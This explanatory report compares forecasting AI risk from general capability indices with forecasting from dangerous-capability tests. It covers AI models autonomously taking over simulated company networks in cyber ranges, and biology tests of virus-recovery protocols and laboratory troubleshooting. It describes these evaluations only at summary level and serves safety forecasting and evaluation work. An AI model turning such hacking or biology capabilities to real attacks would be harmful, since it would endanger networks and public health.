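# Forecasting AI risk from general capability indices or from specific dangerous capabilities

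## What are the two ways to forecast AI risk?

People who forecast AI risk estimate when AI models will be able to do things that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments and AI companies want these estimates early, because safeguards take time to prepare. Forecasters make them in two main ways. Some forecast general AI progress, using one overall score per model, and infer from that forecast when a particular danger will arrive. Others use evidence about the danger itself, for example by forecasting hacking ability from tests of hacking.

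One question a forecaster might ask is when an AI model will first carry out a complete attack on a company network without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, tests for this with a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. A model first succeeded in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. A couple of months earlier, a forecaster could have tried to forecast this date in either of the two ways.

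### Extending the record on cyber tests

A direct forecast starts from evidence about the capability in question, such as a trend in test results or expert judgment. Before April 2026, the record of results on The Last Ones was short. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results for seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on that network and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Models did better when they could use more computing power during the attack. Each tenfold increase produced roughly the same gain, with no sign of levelling off, so a forecast that extends these results has to specify an amount of computing power as well as a date.

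The forecaster could also use the institute's larger collection of short hacking exercises. Such results are usually summarized as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at 16 minutes for 80% success, and gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Twenty hours is 75 times 16 minutes, so reaching it would take a little over six doublings. At that pace, this would take about 29 months, which points to early 2028. The institute's previous estimate, a doubling every 8 months, points to late 2029.

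Both dates are badly wrong, for two reasons. First, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were far above the trend. Second, the calculation compares results with different success rates and token budgets (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The 16-minute figure is for 80% success with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, while Mythos Preview succeeded 30% of the time with up to 100 million. So even a forecast that uses hacking results to predict hacking ability may need to convert what was measured into what is being predicted.

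A direct record can also end, because much of it comes from benchmarks, and benchmarks can saturate. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. It saturates when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Cybench, for example, has 40 hacking puzzles from four competitions, and a model's score is the share it solves. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview has more or less reached the top score. Saturation can set in below 100%, because some benchmarks contain faulty tasks. Epoch AI treats 95% as the ceiling on CyberGym, a large set of past software flaws, because about one in twenty of its descriptions is too vague to work from.

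The institute's short exercises have nearly reached the same point. Only six of them would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

### Extending a general index

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so researchers combine many of them to track progress over longer periods. A capability index summarises a model's results on many benchmarks as one number. Epoch AI calculates one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by estimating model ability and benchmark difficulty together. Its scale is set by arbitrarily assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch AI explains that a score is meaningful only when compared with another model's or converted into an expected score on a particular benchmark.

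A derived forecast extends the trend of an index and then converts the result into another measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year on its index, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Three more years at that rate would add 1.65 units. The resulting level converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

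To forecast results on The Last Ones, the forecaster would have needed a different conversion, from index value to steps completed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) assumes an S-shaped curve between a general measure and a benchmark score. The score stays near zero while the benchmark is too hard, rises quickly, then levels off near the maximum. If every model so far has scored near zero, a forecaster can only guess where the rise will begin. A derived forecast therefore bases its trend on many models and benchmarks, but its conversion may depend on the same few cyber results that a direct forecaster would use.

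### From general ability to harm

Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. A model can have such an ability without harming anyone. General ability leads to harm only if it produces performance on a dangerous task, that performance helps a real person do something they could not otherwise do (or do as well), and that person uses the help and succeeds.

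This help is called uplift, meaning how much more people can do with an AI model than without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose to measure uplift as a ratio, dividing the performance of people with the model by that of people with only ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If nobody succeeds without the model and some succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat that as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability.

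In a biological example from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with AI models and some with the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times higher in the AI group, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The uplift ratio would be lower than 4.7, and it depends on the internet group's success rate. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have, an uplift ratio of 3.4. If half had succeeded, the ratio would be only about 1.65.

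Uplift still isn't harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, call capabilities "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk", and show what the missing part might look like. In their scenario a criminal group tricks its way into a large company by email, installs malware, then steals data or money or demands a ransom. Expected yearly damage is a product of six quantities:

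- the number of groups that attempt this
- the attempts each makes in a year
- the chance of getting in
- the chance of then building and installing working malware
- the chance of then reaching the goal
- the damage per successful attack

Without AI, the malware step had a 25% chance of success. Cybersecurity experts who were asked about this step alone put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that saturates Cybench, which some models now do. If nothing else changes, going from 25% to 35% raises expected damage by 40%, and going to 65% multiplies it by 2.6. But the panel was small and its members disagreed widely. Only seven people answered every question, and the analysts dropped two experts' answers over a misreading. The other five quantities would probably change too, since cheaper attacks may draw in more groups and better defences may stop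 more of them.

The newest cyber result shows the same gap between performance and harm. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that in every completed run, two OpenAI models took over a better-secured network that had no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. That time and cost hint at how much the models might help an unskilled attacker. But the models ran without their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

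The two kinds of forecast enter this chain at different places.

| Link in the chain | Example of a measurement | Forecast that enters here |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | A model's ECI value | Forecast of an index |
| Performance on a dangerous task | Steps completed on The Last Ones | Direct forecast, or a derived forecast after conversion |
| Uplift for a real person | Novices' odds of writing feasible laboratory instructions | Direct forecast of a human trial, or a prediction of uplift from benchmark scores |
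| Harm | Yearly damage from attacks on companies | Neither, without a model of attackers, attempts and damage |

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, because human trials take months and new models appear faster than that. They would fit a regression of measured uplift on benchmark scores using data from older models, and run new trials only as spot checks or when a model's predicted uplift is worryingly high.

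### Thresholds and lead time

Developers and governments usually set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will act, instead of waiting for evidence of harm. In hacking, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the threshold as the point where a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's biology threshold, as quoted by Vaccaro and colleagues, concerns whether models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. That is a threshold on uplift, so a forecast of test scores needs one more step, from scores to uplift, to predict when a model will reach it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) criticize company frameworks more broadly for setting thresholds on capabilities without measuring the risk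 itself.

A threshold is useful only if it leaves people some lead time, between the warning and the event, to prepare safeguards. The lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough measure of this lead time. Once a closed model shows a new hacking ability, defenders have until an open-weight model matches it to prepare, because anyone can then use that ability. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tests. The lag has since narrowed to 4 to 7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

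To get early warning of a dangerous ability, companies try to test for a weaker one that should appear first. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that this is safe. The time between the two abilities may be shorter than the time between tests, or one improvement may produce both at once. A forecast can help with the first problem by showing that tests need to be more frequent, but it helps little with the second if it relies on the same weaker ability.

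### Accuracy, meaning and use

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good: it matches what the forecaster believes, it matches what then happens, and it benefits people who act on it. The last two, accuracy and usefulness for decisions, apply to AI forecasts with little change. AI forecasts should also be judged by what a reader can learn about harm from the predicted number, because hardly anyone knows what an ECI of 160 would mean for a hospital's computer network, whereas everyone already knows what rain is.

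A forecast can do well on one of these standards and badly on another. Someone might predict next year's best ECI value to within a couple of points, helped by the fact that the index averages many benchmarks, so odd results partly cancel out. But a security official might learn nothing from that prediction. A forecast that a model will complete The Last Ones by a certain month is much easier to interpret, but it rests on little data, and actual progress outpaced the institute's cyber trends twice within months.

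Forecasts that are equally inaccurate can also differ in usefulness. One that puts a capability a year too early may lead a company to spend money on defences before it needs them, while one that puts it a year too late could leave the company with no defences at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends linking forecasts to decision-makers' choices, with observable triggers such as an AI system finishing a software project of several weeks by itself. Direct forecasts seem to suit that advice, because many thresholds describe such events. But they need a test that AI systems haven't saturated, and in June 2026 Epoch AI could find no such benchmark for discovering flaws in source code. Where no such test exists, forecasters may only be able to extend the trend in a general capability index.

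### Everything, one field or one task

An index and a direct measure differ in degree, because an index can be as broad or narrow as its makers choose. The ECI covers nearly everything. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software work, which is related to hacking but broader. Its results imply that these horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months that the AI Security Institute had estimated for cyber tasks.

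A domain index is a capability index built only from benchmarks in one field. Epoch AI publishes one for hacking, the Cyber ECI. In June 2026 it put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the hacking trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. The Last Ones is one of its inputs, so the result that answered the direct question in April also moved the index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The Cyber ECI can therefore show a sudden jump in hacking ability, but not whether hacking has improved faster than other capabilities over the years.

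Even an index that covers a single field may be too broad. The Cyber ECI draws mostly on tests of exploiting known flaws, where Mythos Preview was a clear leap. Epoch AI noted that it is less certain whether the model was also a leap in finding new flaws. In curl, a heavily audited software library, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A forecaster worried about one particular kind of attack might therefore rely on a single test, such as The Last Ones. In February, that forecaster would have had results from seven models, none of which had completed the test.

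## How do capability indices turn many test scores into one number?

A general index uses far more data than seven models' results on The Last Ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method behind the ECI and uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the scores that would exist if every model had taken every test, because there is little reason to run an old model on a test where it would score zero, or a new one on a test where it would score near 100%. A plain average of the available scores would therefore overrate models that took only easy tests.

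### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Epoch AI gets around this by estimating how hard each test is at the same time as how able each model is. The approach comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each AI model gets one number, its ability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. Together they give the score that the model should achieve:

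expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which gives the S-shaped curve described earlier. When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

The slope controls how quickly the score rises around that point. WeirdML, a coding benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI. A steep test separates models of similar ability well, but only over a narrow range, so it saturates sooner.

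An invented example shows how the formula compares models that share no test. Suppose an easy test has difficulty 130, a hard test has difficulty 150, and both have a slope of 0.2. A model named Alder takes only the easy test and scores 88%. Running the formula backwards gives

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

For Alder, 0.88 divided by 0.12 is 7.3, the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, and 2 divided by 0.2 is 10. Alder's ability is therefore 140. Another model, Birch, takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its ability is 150, which is 10 points higher than Alder's despite Birch's much lower score.

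The two difficulties are estimated from models that took both tests. Suppose a model named Cedar scores 95% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. The formula puts Cedar about 15 points above the easy test and 5 points below the hard one, so the tests must be about 20 points apart. The comparison between Alder and Birch depends entirely on models like Cedar.

Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties and slopes in advance, so software searches for the values that together bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch AI doesn't give the software release dates or training compute (the computing power used to train a model). If the resulting abilities rise in a straight line over time, that is a finding, because the formula doesn't force them to.

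Reducing each model to one number loses information. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures how much by comparing expected scores with real ones. On average, the formula accounts for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. Its difficulty estimates are least certain for new, very hard benchmarks, where nearly every model still scores close to zero, and according to the paper these estimates are probably too high.

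### Fixing the scale

Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects an expected score. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves expected scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes, so someone has to pick a zero and a unit for the scale. In the paper, a language test called WinoGrande sets both, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead uses the two AI models mentioned earlier, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores have no uncertainty because they are fixed, and the range around any other model's score shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

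Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The two rises are equal in one exact sense, because on a test with a slope of 0.2, ten more points always multiply the odds of success by about 7.4. But rises that multiply the odds equally needn't be equal in anything a forecaster cares about. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every available measure of AI capability has this problem. A claim such as "progress is accelerating" requires a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat, and he thinks AI has no such scale.

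Epoch AI used to require results on four benchmarks before it would score a model. It now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% is compatible with a wide range of abilities.

In November 2026 Epoch AI switched from finding the single best-fitting set of numbers for the formula to using a Bayesian method. This method starts by treating a very wide range of abilities and difficulties as equally likely, then calculates how probable each combination is given the observed scores. A model's ECI is now the average of its plausible values, and Epoch AI publishes it with a range that has a 90% probability of containing the model's ability. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes less noise near the ends of the scale, so the typical error at an expected score of 90% is 60% of what it is at 50%.

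This makes direct comparisons possible. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The probabilities are calculated on the assumption that one number describes a model, so they don't include the chance that the index measures the wrong thing.

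### Averages, components and hours

The simplest alternative is a weighted average, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses for its Intelligence Index. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories. These average 26.05, and the official score is 26.0.

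Anyone can check that sum and see what the firm has decided to value. FrontierCode, a programming test, has a weight of 15%, so scoring ten points higher on it adds 1.5 points to the index. Another 5% of the index rewards models for leaving a factual question unanswered instead of guessing, so a model can move up without solving any more problems. None of the nine tests mainly measures hacking. The average doesn't correct for the difficulty of the tests, which is a drawback for long-run forecasting. When models score near the maximum, the firm has to replace the tests, and the scale changes.

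Principal component analysis derives the weights from the data. It finds the weighted combination of test scores that varies most between models, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an analysis of this kind by Greg Burnham on essentially the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation. One corresponds roughly to the ECI. Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because Claude models tend to be strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. Hacking draws on coding, so a forecast of cyber risk that uses only the main component may leave out useful information.

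METR's time horizon is also one number per model, but it measures difficulty in human time. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the human time grows. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It is given in minutes or hours, which most readers find easier to picture than index points. In November 2026, the best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

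METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledged that all of the original tasks involved software engineering or research. The human times are also less reliable than they appear, because some are estimates. In the version that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So METR's data support a claim about the pace of progress better than a claim that a model can do 27 hours of work.

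Even the pace of progress may depend on where a model is on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

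### Extending the line

Researchers usually forecast an index by fitting a straight line to the scores of only the models that set a record when they came out. Epoch AI did this in September 2026 with 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year and passes through 162 in early June 2026. Five more months at that rate add about 6 points, so the forecast for 12 November is 168.

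Epoch AI puts a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1 around that figure. It calculated the interval by redrawing the line 500 times with slightly different versions of the scores, then allowing for how far individual models usually fall from the line. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, against a previous record of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. That score is at the very top of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. The forecast uses scores from before the Bayesian revision and 174 comes from after it, so the comparison is slightly unfair. But the revision moved scores by about 1 point on average, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 6. Bogaart and colleagues mention the idea that AI is speeding up its own development, but caution that this score is a single data point.

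The longer forecast in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from late 2025, assumed an increase of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On the paper's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Those models are 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.55 units is about 13 ECI points, and the forecast can be compared roughly with later scores.

| Date | Forecast, converted to ECI | Best score | Model |
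|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | about 161 | 162.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | about 166 | 174 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The forecast was very good for about the first eight months. Within the next five months it was 8 points too low, which is more than half a year of progress at the forecast rate. The paper had warned that the forecast could prove too high if growth in training compute slowed, or too low if AI began to accelerate AI research.

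It also includes a backtest, which tests the method on past data using only what was known at the time. A line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The paper uses that date as a hard case because the first reasoning models were just arriving, and reasoning models set every record after that. Both misses were underestimates. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a straight-line forecast will always lag when progress speeds up.

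### Can an index reveal a speed-up?

If straight-line forecasts fail when progress changes pace, it would help to detect the change early. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests whether the index can do this, using simulated benchmark scores in which progress suddenly doubles in speed. The researchers fitted a line with one bend to the estimated abilities, and counted the speed-up as detected if the line was steep enough after the bend compared with before. With moderate noise, detection took two to three months.

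They then ran the test on simulated data with no speed-up, and it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average (14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period covered). If one period in five contained a real doubling of speed and the test caught every one, false alarms would still outnumber correct ones by about three to two. The paper recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

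In the real data, progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the researchers' threshold of two. METR's data contain a similar change in 2024, when the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four.

Later work strengthened the case for a speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of progress, then tested how well each predicted later data up to a year ahead, with six months as the main test. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no speed-up, though it covered only about a year before reasoning models.

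Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, but they diverge when extended, and one of them, the hyperbola, reaches infinity on a particular date. The measures that accelerated cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI warns that abilities whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Much of laboratory biology seems to fall into that group. Breaking into a test network probably does not, because success is easy to verify.

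### Which tests count, and who reports them

An index can be wrong even when the mathematics is right, because its makers choose which tests to include. The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. It also says that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count roughly twice, even if models answered no new questions. Similarly, if researchers publish five mathematics tests for every one on biology, the index will mostly reflect performance in mathematics. A model built for one field can be excellent at it and still get a low ECI.

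Some of the scores come from the models' own developers, who can report the tests on which their models do well and leave out the others. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could bias its index, and tries to reduce the bias by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. This helps most with the leading models, because many people test them. The index score of a less prominent model with few results depends more on what its developer chose to publish.

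Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks, so that scores rise faster than the underlying ability. This can distort other models' index scores as well as the tuned model's own. In the invented example, suppose Cedar scored 95% on the easy test only because its developer had tuned it to that test, and would otherwise have scored 88%. The real distance between the tests would then be 15 points, not 20, and Birch's real lead over Alder would be 5 points, not 10, even though nobody had tuned either of them. A real index has many overlapping models, so one tuned model distorts it less, but the distortion would not average out if many developers tuned their models this way.

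Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the best closed ones than they are. An official who used that gap to estimate lead time would underestimate the time left to prepare.

### Revisions that change the scale

Every index changes as its makers add tests and fix mistakes. Epoch AI estimates all models' scores together, so new data can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Epoch AI once put Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, and by September 2026 its score was 153.06, a difference too small to matter much.

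Changes to a weighted average can be larger. At the end of May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 and GPT-5.5 scored 60 on version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's index, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, on which the same models scored 56 and 55 and the new leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Joining the two series would show the top score falling from 61 to 60, even though Claude Fable 5 scored four points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on the same version.

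In January 2026, METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and more than doubled the number of very long ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made progress look faster, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Ten doublings would take about four and a half years at the old pace and about three and a half at the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and so measure a slightly different trend.

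*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines whether public data can support forecasts with specific dates, using records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. It compares METR's old and new horizons on a logarithmic scale for the seven systems that had both. If the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same amount, the slope of the line relating them would be 1. The slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a model with twice another's horizon on the old version would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR reported, so the stretched scale seems to account for most of the apparent speed-up.

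The comparison covers only seven systems, though, and the interval barely excludes 1. With so few systems, it would detect a stretch of the observed size only 63% of the time, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would require 31 systems. The calculation also treats the old horizons as exact, although METR's range for GPT-5 was 68 to 281 minutes.

A similar comparison of two versions of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, shows that the result can depend on the scale used for the scores. For the six systems that had taken both, the slope was 0.976 when Costa converted the scores to log-odds, as the ECI formula does, and 1.312 with plain percentages. In log-odds, the newer test looks harder but separates models about as much as the old one does, while in percentages it separates them more. Costa treats the comparison as a stress test because the newer version also changed the questions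 and the number of answer options.

The audit found two other weaknesses in the public record. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, so most of the evidence could share the same errors. And only seven of the 62 systems had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Forecasters who want to measure progress against compute instead of time therefore have very little data, especially for recent models, because none of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had a compute estimate. Costa wants every dated forecast to specify the version of the benchmark, how it was linked to earlier versions, and the settings and computing budget used to run the models.

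## How are dangerous capabilities measured and forecast directly?

Forecasting a dangerous capability directly, without an index, requires testing that capability on enough models to show a trend. Hacking comes closest to meeting this requirement. Several organisations test it, and some express the results in human working time, a measure that forecasters can extrapolate. In biology, most tests compare models with human experts, and the best models already outperform the experts on many of them. Tests of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, are newer and have produced almost no series of results to extrapolate.

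### Hacking puzzles and simulated networks

The basic hacking test is the capture-the-flag task. Evaluators hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a security weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to read it. Scoring is simple because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. The AI Security Institute's short hacking exercises are of this kind. According to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the full set has 96 tasks, and the institute uses 70 of them to compare newer models with older ones. Of those 70, 18 need a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten.

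Success rates at each level give a rough record of progress. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice tasks in late 2023 and about half the time two years later. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time. But the apprentice and expert figures shouldn't be read as a single trend, because the institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on expert tasks and only 2.5 million on apprentice ones. The comparison set also has only eight expert tasks, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the success rate.

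A real attack requires many such steps in sequence, so evaluators also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through by itself. The Last Ones, the 32-step range described earlier, has about 20 machines. Evaluators count completed steps as well as full takeovers, which lets a forecaster see progress before any model succeeds. Mythos Preview, for example, completed 22 steps on average, although most of its attempts did not end in a full takeover.

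In this test, the model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and it was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed on Cooling Tower, the range with an industrial control system. This failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

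Within weeks, the AI Security Institute tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. This checkpoint took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A series with one result per model release would miss an improvement like this.

The institute's newest range, Zero Energy, is the better-secured network with no planted route. Two OpenAI models took it over in all 23 completed runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to build it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt, so the success rate went from 0% to 100% with no intermediate results to extrapolate from. The two successful models still differed in time and cost. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while the median GPT-6.2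 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. The setup error mentioned earlier also effectively gave the models a foothold. Thesis9 reported that the next version will test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start inside it. The institute has so far tested only OpenAI's models on the range, so it can't yet compare models from different developers.

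### Cyber time horizons

Capture-the-flag results are easier to extrapolate when evaluators assign each task the time it would take a human. The AI Security Institute timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The two doubling times given earlier are based on these task times. The first, estimated in November 2025, was about eight months, and the second, estimated in February 2026 for the period since late 2024, was 4.7 months.

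To check whether one unusual model had produced the faster figure, the institute refitted the trend with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, also found faster recent progress when it tested models with the help of ten security professionals. Its doubling time was 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two recent figures differ by a month per doubling, or half a year over six doublings.

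The institute then began to run out of tasks hard enough to measure time horizons. Estimating a horizon requires failures as well as successes, since the curve has to show where a model starts to fail. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks, so the data showed that their horizons were long but put only a loose upper limit on them. In May 2026 the institute said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

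### Knowledge, protocols and troubleshooting in biology

Biology tests measure abilities ranging from answering factual questions to helping with experiments. To test knowledge, the AI Security Institute uses more than 280 open-ended biology questions that people with PhDs or equivalent experience answer correctly 38% of the time. By late 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts, or roughly 61% correct.

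A model can know a lot of biology and still be little help when an experiment fails. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) designed the *Virology Capabilities Test* to measure the practical knowledge needed for troubleshooting. It has 322 questions, many with images, about problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. The institute's troubleshooting questions are similar but extend beyond virology.

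In protocol tests, an AI model has to write complete step-by-step instructions for laboratory work instead of answering one question. The institute uses AI models to score each protocol from 1 to 10 for feasibility, and a score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. To check the scores, the institute tried some of the protocols in a laboratory.

| Institute's test | Experts' score | Milestone for AI models |
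|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 38% | Passed experts in early 2024 |
| Troubleshooting from text | 44% | Passed experts in mid-2024 |
| Writing protocols | Not given as a percentage | First feasible protocols in late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Passed experts in mid-2025 |

The dates suggest that models acquired knowledge first and the ability to give help based on images last. But this sequence has happened only once, which isn't enough to show that a new skill will follow an older one by a predictable time. Models also lagged on some longer tasks. In a genetic design exercise, for example, they could find the information they needed online but struggled to finish the design.

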